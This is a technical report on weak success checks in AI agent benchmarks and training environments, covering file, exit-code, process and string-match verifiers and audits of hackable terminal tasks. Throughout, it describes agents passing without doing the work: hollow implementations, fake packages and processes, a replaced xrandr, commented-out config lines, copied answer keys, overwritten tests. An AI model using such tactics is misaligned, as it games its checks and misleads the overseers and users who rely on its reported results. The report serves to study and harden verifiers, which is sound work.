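# Weak success checks in web, file-system, data and tool-use tasks for AI agents

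## What a success check is and when it is too weak

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a computer. It reads an instruction, then repeatedly calls tools and looks at the results until it stops. Researchers measure how good an agent is by counting how many tasks it completes from a set called a benchmark. Reading thousands of attempts by hand is slow and expensive, so a program usually decides which ones succeeded. The same kind of program often supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A mistake in the program can therefore distort a ranking of agents and affect the behavior of agents trained with it.

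### From instruction to verdict

The running example is an office chore. An agent is given a folder of 40 invoices and told to find those more than 30 days overdue, write their ids and their total to a file called report.csv, move the originals to an archive folder, and change nothing else. Seven invoices qualify, and they add up to 18,450 dollars.

The initial state is the folder as the agent finds it, with an empty archive beside it. The trajectory is the agent's messages, its tool calls and what the tools return. The final state is the files as they stand when the agent stops. A program called the verifier then evaluates the success predicate, the condition an attempt has to meet to count as a success, and returns pass, fail or a score. Task writers often also provide a reference solution, a worked solution that the verifier has to accept. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*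 recommends one for each task, since it proves that the task can be solved and that the grading works in at least one case.

The trajectory and the final state can conflict. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent tells the customer that the flight is booked, but the real outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares several benchmarks, which differ in how much of this evidence the verifier gets. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the verifier receives the messages plus the database before and after. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it receives only the file system that the agent left. When both the trajectory and the final state bear on a requirement, Zhang and colleagues go by the final state, because an agent can write that it canceled a booking without canceling it.

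Code with unit tests is comparatively easy to check. If the task is to write a sorting function, the verifier can call that function on lists the agent never saw, and a wrong function is accepted only if it passes on all of them. Test suites still miss edge cases, but the developer can always add more inputs. The invoice task has no function to call. The agent did the archiving once, in one folder, so the verifier can only check whichever traces of that work its developer thought to inspect. The developer also has to guess what wrong attempts will look like, since, as Zhang and colleagues point out, no attempts exist yet when someone writes the verifier.

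*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how hard it is to write a success check. It had 19 models write verifiers for 222 tasks. When the verifiers only had to check which functions an agent called and with what arguments, they accepted 79.2% of correct solutions on average. The rate was 40.2% for code and lowest, at 27.7%, for tasks that depend on the agent's interactions or the resulting state. These figures cover verifiers written by models rather than people, and they measure excessive strictness, whereas this report is mainly about checks that are too weak.

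### Correct outcomes and accepted outcomes

For a given task and initial state, an outcome is the final state an attempt leaves, together with any answer the agent gives. G is the set of possible outcomes that fulfil the task, and A is the set that the verifier accepts. An outcome in A but not in G is a false positive, and an outcome in G but not in A is a false rejection. The verifier makes no errors exactly when A = G.

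Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, call this property outcome validity, meaning that the evaluation result is positive if and only if the task succeeded. They distinguish it from task validity, which holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability the task is meant to measure. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, lacks task validity because an agent that does nothing passes 38% of its airline tasks. Seven of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed had flaws in outcome validity, and seven had flaws in task validity.

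G usually contains more outcomes than it seems to. The ids in report.csv could come in any order, the total could read 18450 or 18,450.00, and the file may or may not have a header row. An agent only has to produce one outcome in G, but a verifier, as Yin and colleagues observe, has to accept every valid solution and reject the invalid ones. An author who shrinks A to keep out bad outcomes can therefore easily exclude some of G as well.

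Some false positives matter much more than others. A report whose total is off by a cent because of a rounding error takes as much work to produce as a correct one, so a verifier that accepts it is imprecise but offers no shortcut. A verifier does offer a shortcut when A contains wrong outcomes that take far less effort than anything in G. Let c(x) be the least effort that produces outcome x. A success predicate is weak when the minimum of c over the false positives is far below its minimum over G. Effort has no agreed unit here, but the number of tool calls is a rough measure. The attempt that takes the least effort is the no-op, which does nothing and leaves the final state equal to the initial state. The near-miss, which differs from a correct outcome by one missing step or one wrong value, is at the high-effort end.

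### Why no verifier has one error rate

Two rates describe how A and G overlap. For an attempt with outcome x,

- true-positive rate = P(x ∈ A | x ∈ G), the share of correct attempts that pass;
- false-positive rate = P(x ∈ A | x ∉ G), the share of wrong attempts that pass.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, also uses "false-positive rate" to mean the share of wrong attempts that pass. This is easy to confuse with the share of passes that are wrong, which can be much higher. If 90 of 100 attempts are wrong and all ten correct ones pass, a false-positive rate of 10% produces nine false passes out of 19, or nearly half.

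More importantly, both probabilities are defined over a population of attempts, which can change while A and G stay the same. Suppose a verifier for the invoice task only checks whether the archive holds seven files. With an agent that tends to give up early, its false-positive rate will be close to zero, because the archive stays empty. The same verifier will have a false-positive rate of 100% with an agent that has learned to put any seven files in the archive.

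Measured rates move in just this way. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a vision-language model acting as judge had a false-positive rate of 15.4% on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, and 27.9% on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, ran an open-source checker of mathematical answers on 60 wrong responses, and it accepted ten. All ten were of a single type, in which the right number appears somewhere in the prose without a marked final answer. A test set made only of that type would have given 100%, and one without it 0%. (Whether those responses are wrong at all depends on Ray's rule that a final answer needs a marker, so even G is partly a decision.)

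The responses a verifier has to judge also change as agents improve. Gupta and Joshi report a verifier that caught 68% of wrong responses from a weak generator but 17% from a stronger one. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), training with a verifier that accepted wrong numbers inside an interval near the right one drove the overall false-positive rate close to 1. A low false-positive rate at the start of training is therefore little evidence that such a verifier will remain reliable.

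A measured false-positive rate of zero is also suspect. Another validator in Ray's tests rejected 80 out of 80 bad tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A verifier that rejects everything has a false-positive rate of zero, so the true-positive rate has to be reported with it. In Yin and colleagues' study, the verifiers that the model GPT-5.6-sol wrote for state tasks accepted none of the deliberate attacks, but they also accepted only 23.0% of the correct solutions. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, reports counts of confirmed false positives rather than a rate, on the grounds that a rate needs a declared sampling frame.

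### What has to change and what has to stay

The invoice instruction requires some changes and forbids all others. The postcondition is the part of correctness that covers the required changes: the report must exist with the right contents, and the seven originals must be in the archive. The frame condition covers everything that must stay unchanged, including the other 33 invoices, the text inside the seven that moved, and the rest of the disk. A side effect is any unrequested change to stored data. Abrich applies the terms "postcondition" and "frame condition" to agent verifiers, and counts an extra copy of a requested record as a breach of the frame condition.

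Both terms come from program specification, where whoever writes a procedure has to state what it leaves alone as well as what it does. The second term goes back to the frame problem, which researchers ran into in the 1960s when they tried to make programs reason about actions in formal logic. To prove that someone can look up a friend's number and then phone them, the program needed an extra premise that the person still has a telephone after opening the phone book. With n actions and m facts about the world, as many as m × n such statements might be needed. People leave them out without noticing. Someone who tells a colleague to archive seven invoices rarely adds "and don't delete the rest", and someone who writes a verifier from that instruction can easily omit the same clause.

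Frame conditions also require more evidence, because a verifier needs the initial state, or a stored copy of it, to confirm that something stayed the same. Under the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, a comparison of states should cover irrelevant parts as well as relevant ones, for instance unchanged files as well as changed ones.

A check that relies on a stored copy of a value can give wrong results when the starting state changes, as *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) found in a web task. The instruction was to assign a garden plot to someone while keeping the plot's status. One verifier, written by a language model that could see a version of the database where the status was Active, required "Active" at the end. When the researchers changed the starting status to Dormant, that verifier rejected attempts that correctly kept Dormant and accepted one that wrongly switched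 the plot to Active. A second verifier, which read the status from the initial state each time, judged all the outcomes correctly in both versions.

### Weak predicates and tampering

An agent can also pass by tampering, which means altering the verifier or its inputs. SWE-Lancer, a software-engineering benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without solving any task. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) define reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, either on the function that computes the reward or on the information that reaches it. They explicitly exclude "gaming" a reward function.

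Exploiting a weak success check counts as gaming rather than tampering. An agent that passes by leaving an empty report.csv hasn't interfered with the verifier, which runs as written but returns the wrong verdict. Gaming and tampering therefore need different fixes: moving the verifier to a machine the agent can't reach stops the agent from overwriting tests, but the empty report still passes.

The line between a weak predicate and tampering is sometimes blurry. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking in a related but not identical way, into flawed scoring rules and badly constrained environments, and describes the boundary as fuzzy. In the invoice task, suppose the verifier computes the expected answer from the invoices as they stand at the end. An agent could edit the due dates until nothing is overdue, then submit a report with no ids and a total of zero. It seems fair to call this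 a weak predicate, because the agent used only ordinary file access, or tampering with an input, because the agent changed the data from which the verifier computes the answer.

### Five naive checks for the invoice task

Here are five checks a hurried author might write, each with the wrong outcome that is easiest to produce and still passes. The second assumes that the agent does the job with a script and that the verifier reads the script's exit status, the number a program returns when it finishes (0 conventionally means no error).

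| Check | Cheapest wrong outcome that passes | What the agent skipped |
|---|---|---|
| report.csv exists | An empty report.csv | All of the actual work |
| The script exits with 0 | An empty script, with every invoice untouched | All of the actual work |
| The report contains the right total | A report with 18450 in it and nothing else | Listing the ids, archiving |
| The archive holds seven files | Seven new empty files in the archive | Finding the invoices, writing the report, moving the originals |
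| The listed ids are correct | A report that lists no ids | All of the actual work |

The last row follows from the natural way to check the ids, which is to loop over the report and fail if any listed invoice is not overdue. If the list is empty, the loop never runs, so nothing fails. Comparing the whole list with the seven expected ids fixes this. The easiest wrong outcome that still passes is then a report with the right ids but no total, and an untouched archive, which at least requires the agent to find the overdue invoices.

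The check on the total is the best of the five as they stand. Unless the total appears somewhere in the folder, an agent has to find the right invoices and add them up, or make a very lucky guess. Seven is much easier to guess, especially for an agent in training that gets many tries at the same task.

Requiring all five checks at once, with the repaired comparison of ids, removes most of the ways to pass without doing the task. An agent could still pass by writing a correct report, putting seven empty files in the archive and leaving the originals where they were, but it would already have done nearly all the work. The five checks do not enforce the frame condition, however, so an agent that does everything the instruction asks and then deletes the other 33 invoices still passes.

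## Checks that a file exists, a command succeeds or a text is present

Many of the best-documented weak checks come from command-line tasks. In these tasks, an agent installs software, repairs a configuration or writes a script inside a container, an isolated Linux system that exists only for that task. When the agent stops, the verifier checks for something a correct solution would leave behind, such as a file, an exit status, a running process, an installed package or a line of text. Such a check takes a line or two of code and the reference solution passes it, but an agent can often pass it without solving the task.

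### Files and copies

A file-existence check reads one entry in a directory. The task author takes the entry as a sign that a certain program ran and produced the file, but the entry doesn't record which program created the file or whether the contents are any good.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training task in which an agent had to fix a C++ program that finds the fastest route between two data centers and writes it to a file. The instructions prohibited a separate Python or Bash solution. The verifier checked that the compiled C++ program existed and that the output file contained the right route, but it never ran the program. The agent's C++ version kept timing out, so the agent wrote a Python script that computed the correct route, and received full reward even though the user still had no working C++ program.

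Checking a file's contents as well as its existence helps, but the check can still pass when the agent hasn't done the task. In an example from *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), an agent replaced a script for cloning disk images with a command that makes a hard link, a second name for the same data on the disk. The verifier checked that the clone existed and matched the original byte for byte, which a hard link always does because both names refer to the same bytes. If those bytes are later damaged, both names lead to the damaged data, so the link doesn't give the protection that a separate copy would.

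Zeng and colleagues also describe a script that was supposed to diagnose disks from SMART data, the health records that drives keep. The agent's script ignored the data and based its diagnoses on file names such as "healthy_ssd" and "failing_hdd". It passed because the names of the test files contained the answers, but it would be useless on a real disk.

### Exit codes and test summaries

By default, a shell script returns the exit status of its last command, so a script in which nine commands fail and the tenth prints "done" still returns 0, the code for success.

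Yao and colleagues found a task in which the exit codes carried no information. The agent had to replace an old program that checks whether a software version meets a requirement and reports the result through its exit code. The old program was broken and returned 0 for everything, even the claim that version 1.9.0 is above 2.0.0. The agent noticed this and wrote a replacement that always exits with 0. The replacement passed because the verifier only compared the two programs.

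A script can also return the correct exit code without having been fixed as the task required. In one task that Zeng and colleagues audited, the agent had to fix a script so that it runs under dash, a small shell that lacks some features of the more common bash. The agent left the bash-specific code alone and added a few lines that restart the script under bash. The output and exit code were then correct on the test machine, which had bash, but the script would fail on a machine with only dash.

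When Yin and colleagues screened existing verifiers for VerifierBench, they removed all 37 of their Terminal-Bench tasks, 35 of them because the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests and expected failures as passes. An expected failure is a failed test that its author had marked in advance as allowed to fail. The evidence covers 190 distinct test cases across the 35 tasks. A pass from this program therefore did not establish that the tests had run and succeeded, though this doesn't mean that agents had been passing the tasks by getting tests skipped.

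Yin and colleagues found a related fault in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix. The verifier gave full credit if the test report was empty, so an agent that changed nothing could pass. As with the loop over an empty list of invoice ids, the verifier returned a pass when there were no recorded failures, even if no test had run.

### Processes and packages

A verifier often checks that a service is running by searching the list of processes for a name, and checks that software is installed by looking in the package manager's records. An agent with administrator rights can fake both the process name and the package record without running the service or installing the software.

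One task shows nearly the whole family at once. It comes from SETA, a large collection of automatically generated terminal tasks, and Zeng and colleagues took it over from an earlier paper, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026). A server has to run browser tests that take screenshots at three resolutions. The agent must therefore install and configure a virtual display, so that xrandr, the standard tool for listing screen modes, reports all three. Agents got past the verifier in three different ways:

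- They built empty packages with the names of the required display driver and utilities, and the package manager listed them as installed.
- They started a dummy process whose command line looked like that of a real display server, and wrote the marker files that a successful startup would leave.
- They replaced xrandr with a short script that prints the three resolutions.

None of these gives the browser a screen to draw on. The fake xrandr is also a borderline case of tampering, because it replaces a tool the verifier relies on. A check that queries the live system can still be worthless if the agent controls the tool that returns the result.

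The archiver task in Yao and colleagues' audit is a milder case. It required a C program that processes old log files, keeps a count of critical entries and watches a folder for new files. The program had to use the operating system's file notifications and save its state atomically, so that another program never reads a half-written file. The verifier looked for a process called "archiver", checked that the output files existed, and compared the counts before and after adding a new log file. It didn't check whether the program was written in C, used the notifications or saved its state atomically.

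Yao and colleagues label this verifier too weak, and it does leave several explicit requirements unchecked. But it tests the program's behavior by adding a file and waiting for the count to change, and a program that passes without exploiting the check has to do most of what the task requires. A Python script that rereads the folder every second might pass with somewhat less work than the C program, but that is a much smaller shortcut than an empty package.

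### Lines in configuration files and logs

A text search over a configuration file shows only that certain characters are present. Whether the software acts on them depends on their position and the rest of the file. In the clearest example from Zeng and colleagues, a service had to wait at startup until the disk holding its data was available. The program that starts services on most Linux systems, systemd, makes a service wait in this way if its configuration contains a line beginning "RequiresMountsFor". The agent added the line with a "#" in front, which made it a comment that systemd ignores. The search found the text and the agent passed, although the startup order had not changed.

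Checks for ordinary values have the same problem. A verifier in Yao and colleagues' audit searched for "LISTEN_PORT=9001" anywhere in a file. It would accept a file that also contains an old, conflicting port setting, or one that sets the port to 90010. The task also required a script that reads the repaired configurations and generates a report from them. The verifier looked for the expected lines in the report but never ran the script, so an agent could write the report by hand.

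Text searches also reject correct work. One task told the agent to make a web server listen on 127.0.0.1:8080, and the agent wrote that address into the configuration. The verifier rejected the line because its search pattern allowed only the port number after the word "listen". In another task, an agent repaired a text-processing program in Rust, and both output files were correct. It got no reward because a third test searched the source code for a particular function name, and the agent had used a different, equally suitable function. A stricter pattern would have made both errors worse.

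A command can appear in a log without having been executed. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web applications, includes a type of attack in which the attacker makes the database pause and infers its contents from the delay. To verify this attack, the benchmark searched the database log for the pause command. Agents could therefore pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it. Zhu and colleagues found that this check inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

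Another check in CVE-Bench tested whether anything had contacted a forbidden server. The attack was supposed to trick the web application into doing so, but the agent shared a network with the server and could pass the check by connecting to it directly. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious when agents passed in trial after trial. After they blocked direct access, success rates fell by 10%.

### How many terminal tasks are hackable

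The largest counts of exploitable verifiers come from three 2026 papers with overlapping authors. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, April 2026) released a dataset of the same name. Zhong and colleagues (June) and Zeng and colleagues (October) build on *Terminal Wrench*.

The researchers took tasks from five collections: the original Terminal-Bench, Terminal-Bench 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Pro, OpenThoughts-TB-dev and SETA. They gave each task to agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, with an added instruction to look for ways to pass without solving the task. The agents did not receive the verifier's source code. More than 40,000 attempts produced at least one hack in each of 395 tasks, which the researchers then attacked more thoroughly. In this second round, 4,848 attempts passed. A language model classified 3,632 of them (75%) as hacks and the rest as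 legitimate solutions. The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks with a judged hack and found no mistakes.

All three papers cite the same 3,632 hacks, yet they give different numbers of hackable tasks.

| Paper | Tasks audited | Hackable | From SETA | From the other four collections | In Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 1,860 | 331 (18%) | 241 | 90 | 14 of 89 |
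| June 2026 | 1,968 | 323 (16%) | 238 | 85 | 13 of 89 |
| October 2026 | 1,860 | 409 (22%) | 238 | 171 | 47 of 89 |

The totals for audited tasks differ because some tasks appear in more than one collection. The five collections add up to 1,968 tasks, but the original Terminal-Bench shares 88 with Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 20 with OpenThoughts-TB-dev. Removing those 108 duplicates leaves 1,860. The June paper removed duplicates from the hackable tasks but not from the total, so its 16% should be about 17%.

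The jump from 323 to 409 is harder to explain. SETA contributes 238 tasks both times, so the whole increase comes from the other four collections, where the count doubles. The October appendix reports the same three models and the same number of passing attempts as in June, and gives no reason for the rise. The April runs can't account for it, because only 395 tasks showed any hack in the first round. Later runs or a change in how the researchers labeled tasks might explain the difference. Until the rise is explained, the figure of 47 out of 89 should be treated with some caution.

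Even so, the lower counts probably miss many hackable tasks. Zhong and colleagues ran a separate experiment on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, 28 of which their audit had found hackable. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models from the audit, tried three times to cheat on each task and passed 43. Some of those passes were legitimate solutions (a judge put the share at about a tenth of all passing attacks), but probably too few to explain the difference. Zeng and colleagues later attacked 102 Terminal-Bench tasks in their original form, again with three attempts each and no view of the verifier. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked 37% of the tasks and the newer Claude Opus 5 hacked 87%.

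A count of hackable tasks therefore depends heavily on who attacks and how often they try. It also doesn't show how often an agent would cheat without being told to. The benchmark's maintainers have since revised 28 of the 89 tasks after community review. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) uses the revised version, 2.1, and describes it as having fewer unknown hacks.

### Weak predicates, tampering and leaked answers

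Some of the 3,632 hacks involve tampering or a leaked answer rather than a weak predicate. In one task from Yao and colleagues' audit, the agent had to reconstruct a scrolling news ticker from a video, and the verifier applied a demanding check, requiring a similarity of at least 0.85 to the true text. The agent's own reconstruction scored 0.368, but the true text was in a readable file next to the video, so the agent copied it and scored 1.0.

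Bercovich and colleagues sorted the hacks into 11 categories, and a single hack can belong to several. The largest category is "hollow implementation", with 2,243 hacks (62%) that pass the tests but contain no real logic. Made-up output appears in 1,071 hacks, and 312 use dead code included only to satisfy a text search.

Four categories cover tampering or leaked answers: reading the verifier's source or an answer key (529), replacing system programs (428), altering shared data (322), and manipulating timers or scores (236). Together they account for between 529 hacks (15%), if the categories overlap as much as possible, and 1,515 (42%), if they don't overlap at all. The other 58% to 85% got past an intact verifier without a leaked answer, which makes weak predicates the most common cause.

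This range is only as reliable as the categories, which are coarse. "Replacing system programs" includes both a fake test runner, which is plainly tampering, and something like the fake xrandr. The categories also don't separate presence checks from other kinds of weak test. The figures count attempts rather than tasks, and two thirds of the hacks come from SETA. According to *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which reuses the dataset, the judge rated some of the hacks "non-serious".

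### Environments made for training

Developers generate thousands of synthetic tasks for reinforcement learning, and these get less scrutiny than benchmarks. Yao and colleagues audited three collections of such tasks by having GPT-5.4 read each task's instruction, verifier and setup files, without running anything, and assign one of eight verdicts. The verdict "verifier too weak" meant that an attempt could pass without solving the task, for instance because the verifier checked only the output's format or searched the source code for keywords.

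| Collection | Verifier too weak | No defect found |
|---|---|---|
| TMax | 40.4% | 35.8% |
| TermiGen | 51.4% | 10.1% |
| TerminalTraj | 67.2% | 3.3% |

These rates are far above the 16–22% from the attack audits, which count only holes that at least one agent found. A model that reads a verifier can also flag holes that no agent would find.

Yao and colleagues also had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge 120 of the TMax tasks without seeing the first model's verdicts. It agreed with the first model on 94 of the 105 tasks judged defective, but on only 6 of the 15 judged clean. The two models gave the same verdict, out of eight possible, on just 22.5% of the tasks, partly because one task can have several defects. The audit is therefore good evidence that most of these tasks are defective, but weaker evidence for the exact share with weak verifiers.

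### Checking the behavior instead of the trace

Most of the checks above can be replaced fairly simply by using what the agent was supposed to build. For the web server, the verifier can send a request to port 8080 and see whether the right application answers. This test accepts any valid way of writing the configuration and rejects a commented-out line. For the C++ program, the verifier can delete the output file, run the program and check that it recreates the file with the right route. For the virtual display, it can open a browser and take the three screenshots.

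When a behavior is hard to trigger, the verifier can query the running system instead. Properly testing the startup order would require a reboot with a slow disk, but systemd can list the dependencies it has loaded, which won't include one that appears only in a comment. The query has to use a tool that the agent couldn't replace. Otherwise, a fake tool could pass the check, as the fake xrandr did.

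When the result is a file, the verifier should compare its content with an answer that the agent couldn't read or infer. In the disk-health task, neutral file names and fresh test data would force the script to read the data. Matching content was not enough for the disk image, so the verifier could change a byte in the original and confirm that the clone stays the same. A check on a test summary should also require that the expected number of tests ran and that all of them passed.

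Behavioral checks can also give wrong results. One of the Terminal-Bench tasks that Yin and colleagues removed requires a filter that strips scripts out of web pages. Its verifier opens the filtered page in a browser and checks that no alert pops up. No alert pops up when the browser fails to start either, so a solution can pass without being tested. A verifier could catch this by first opening an unfiltered page and confirming that the alert appears. Yao and colleagues report the opposite error in a task about a file-upload service, where the verifier sent its test file in a format that the provided server didn't accept, so no correct solution could pass.

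Some tasks can't be verified by checking the final state. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a task that asks an agent to shred files, which means overwriting their data several times before deleting them. Inside the container, a shredded file looks the same as an ordinarily deleted one, because both are gone. They conclude that such a task needs a different evaluation setup, because changing the verifier alone can't fix it.

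## String matches on the agent's final answer

Some tasks end with an answer instead of a changed file. Suppose the owner of the invoice folder asks how much money is overdue. The agent reads the invoices, replies with 18,450 dollars and changes nothing, so the verifier has to judge the reply. The simplest method is a text search, which already goes wrong on configuration files. Replies are even harder to check because they have no fixed syntax and an agent can put any text around the expected words.

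### Three ways to compare an answer

Many web benchmarks take their checks from *WebArena* (2023), a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a discussion forum and GitLab, where programmers store code. WebArena can check the agent's answer, the address of the page where the agent stopped, or the content of a page after the agent has acted. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark of more tedious web tasks, adopts the same protocol and defines three versions of the answer check:

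- `exact_match` passes an answer that is identical to the reference answer. If the reference is "18450", the reply "18450" passes and "18450 dollars" fails.
- `must_include` passes an answer that contains the reference anywhere. "The overdue invoices add up to 18450 dollars" passes.
- `fuzzy_match` asks a language model whether the answer means the same as the reference. A competent judge would pass "eighteen thousand four hundred and fifty dollars", which the other two versions reject.

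Exact matching accepts a single string, which is normally a correct answer, so it has few false positives, but it rejects the same answer written any other way. Substring matching lets the agent answer in a sentence but also accepts many wrong answers. A model judge's errors are harder to predict because they depend on the model and the wording of its prompt.

### Why extra text never hurts

Most false positives of substring matching occur because an answer that contains the reference still passes no matter what text is added before or after it. Here is how the first two checks treat some replies to the invoice question, with "18450" as the reference.

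| Reply | Correct? | Exact match | Substring match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18450 | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| The total is 18450 dollars | Yes | Fail | Pass |
| $18,450.00 | Yes | Fail | Fail |
| 16200, 18450 or 21300 | No | Fail | Pass |
| Not 18450 but 21300 | No | Fail | Pass |
| 118450 | No | Fail | Pass |

The reply with three candidates is the most useful one for an agent trying to pass without doing the task. If a question has few possible answers, such as the names of five products, the agent can pass by listing them all, without finding out which is right.

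Copying out the source text works similarly. An agent asked for a product's price can paste the entire product page, which contains the right price among dozens of other numbers. The agent still has to find the page, so this saves less effort than a list. Copying also fails when the agent has to calculate the answer, unless the right number happens to appear in the text.

The checklist by Zhu and colleagues has three items for substring matching: the check should handle negations such as "not", it should not pass answers that list every possibility, and the reference answer should be too complex to guess. WebArena and τ-bench failed all three.

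Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that outputs all the data on τ-bench. The benchmark's verifier compares the database with the expected one and, on some tasks, also searches the agent's messages for required text. The agent passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. The agent that does nothing already passes 38% and 6.0%, so outputting the data adds only 2 percentage points on the airline tasks and 3.6 on the retail tasks, not the 40% overestimate that Zhu and colleagues attribute to listing answers. They report that the required text is copied word for word from the database in the same shares of tasks, 2% and 3.6%, so the substring check offered essentially no protection on these few tasks.

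Some required texts on τ-bench are as short as "4", so a reply with a few dates, prices or order numbers has a good chance of passing by accident. Requiring an exact match prevents this, but short answers are still easy to guess. If the answer is a count from 1 to 10, with each value equally likely, one guess is right 10% of the time. If an agent in training makes eight independent guesses, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%.

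### How much WebArena overestimates agents

Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena overstates agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2%. They attribute this partly to substring matching, which ignores irrelevant or excess content, and partly to the model judge.

One of the judge's mistakes was to accept an empty reply as correct when a question had no answer. The reference for these questions is "N/A", and the agent is supposed to notice that the website doesn't contain what the user wants. According to Zhu and colleagues' assessment, an agent that does nothing can pass 4.4% of WebArena, or about 36 of the 812 tasks. That is a lot compared with the 14.41% that GPT-4 scored in the original WebArena paper, though GPT-4 didn't necessarily get its passes this way.

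The judge also accepted a wrong number. A user asked how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan Airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes. The agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive but no total, and the judge passed the reply even though the two times add up to 53. The judge may have erred because it had to add the times before comparing them with the reference, although one example can't establish this. A verifier that required the total as a single number would have rejected the reply.

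The estimate of 1.4 to 5.2% is hard to interpret further because Zhu and colleagues don't say how much each flaw contributes. They also contradict themselves about the judge. In the main text they write that WebArena used a judge without validating its accuracy or consistency, but in the detailed assessment they credit WebArena with measuring the judge's accuracy in an appendix. Even good accuracy on ordinary answers wouldn't show how a judge grades an empty one.

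In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to search ten benchmarks for ways to score highly without solving tasks. "Weak string matching" is one of the eight types of flaw they list, but the WebArena exploit they highlight relied on leaked reference answers. An agent that can read the reference answer will pass even a perfect comparison, so larger WebArena exploits like this one don't show that string matching is weaker than described above.

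### Correct answers rejected for their form

String matching also rejects correct work, and on WebArena this may well be the larger error. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks selected from WebArena, using four settings that differed in the number of actions allowed and in whether the agent received written guidance on the procedure. People then reviewed every run that the verifier had failed, and overturned a verdict only if the answer, the screenshots or the website's state showed that the agent had done the task.

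| Setting | Passed by the verifier | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 actions | 49 | 58 |
| 15 actions with guidance | 49 | 61 |
| 25 actions | 43 | 57 |
| 25 actions with guidance | 51 | 63 |

The reviewers found 47 correct runs that the verifier had rejected, 9 to 14 per setting. Counting them as successes raises the success rates by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The verifier had passed 192 runs. If all of those were correct, it passed 192 of 239 correct runs, a true-positive rate of about 80%.

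These errors also distorted the comparison between settings. Without guidance, the agent seemed to complete six fewer tasks when allowed 25 actions instead of 15. After the review, the difference was one task. The two settings with 15 actions were tied before the review, but afterwards the one with guidance was three tasks ahead. Gan and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, so a gap of three tasks could easily be chance. Still, a developer who relied on the original scores might have concluded that a longer limit makes the agent's performance substantially worse.

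Only some of the 47 errors come from string matching. The reviewers' rules allowed for equivalent formats, harmless extra words and lists in a different order. In other runs, the agent had changed the website correctly in a way the verifier missed, or had found the right result and then ended with an invalid command. In one case, the agent had worked out by its fourth step that the drive from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport takes about three hours and 24 minutes, but then formatted its closing actions incorrectly. Gan and colleagues don't count the errors by cause, so 47 is an upper limit on how many a better comparison of answers would fix.

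The reviewers also didn't check the runs that the verifier had passed, so the corrected success rates could only go up, and they may still include false positives of the kind that Zhu and colleagues found. Subtracting one paper's error from the other's wouldn't give a true score, because the two papers used different agents and task sets.

### Better comparisons of strings

The usual fix for false rejections is normalization, which converts both strings to a standard form before comparing them. If the verifier removes currency signs and thousands separators and then reads the result as a number, "$18,450.00" equals "18450". But a rule that deletes all punctuation turns 18,450.00 into 1845000 and −200 into 200. Dates are harder to normalize because 03/04 means March 4 to an American and April 3 to most Europeans, and no rule can determine which one the agent meant.

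Requiring the reference to match at word boundaries prevents some false positives. "118450" no longer passes when the reference is "18450", and "2024" no longer passes when it is "4". A list of candidates that includes the reference still passes, as does "not 18450 but 21300", because the reference appears as a separate word in both.

A verifier can also have a list of forbidden strings, often called `must_exclude`, and fail any answer that contains one. This works when the possible answers form a small, known set. If an order can be pending, shipped or canceled and the right answer is "shipped", forbidding the other two words stops the agent from passing by listing all three. It would also reject a correct answer such as "the order has shipped and is no longer pending". For an open-ended question, the developer would have to predict the wrong answers.

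All three repairs try to extract a clear answer from free text. It is often easier to make the agent submit a value of a specific type. If the verifier accepts exactly one number, the agent can't submit a list, a contradiction or an entire web page. The agent can still guess, so this helps little when there are few possible answers. The instruction also has to state the required format. If it does, Zhu and colleagues count a reply in the wrong format as a genuine failure.

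### Structured answers

El Hattami and colleagues applied this idea to the whole benchmark in *WebArena Verified*, published in 2025. They audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions, and replaced substring matching with comparisons that account for data types and normalize values. For their baseline agent, these changes reduced false rejections by about 11%, a figure that doesn't cover false positives.

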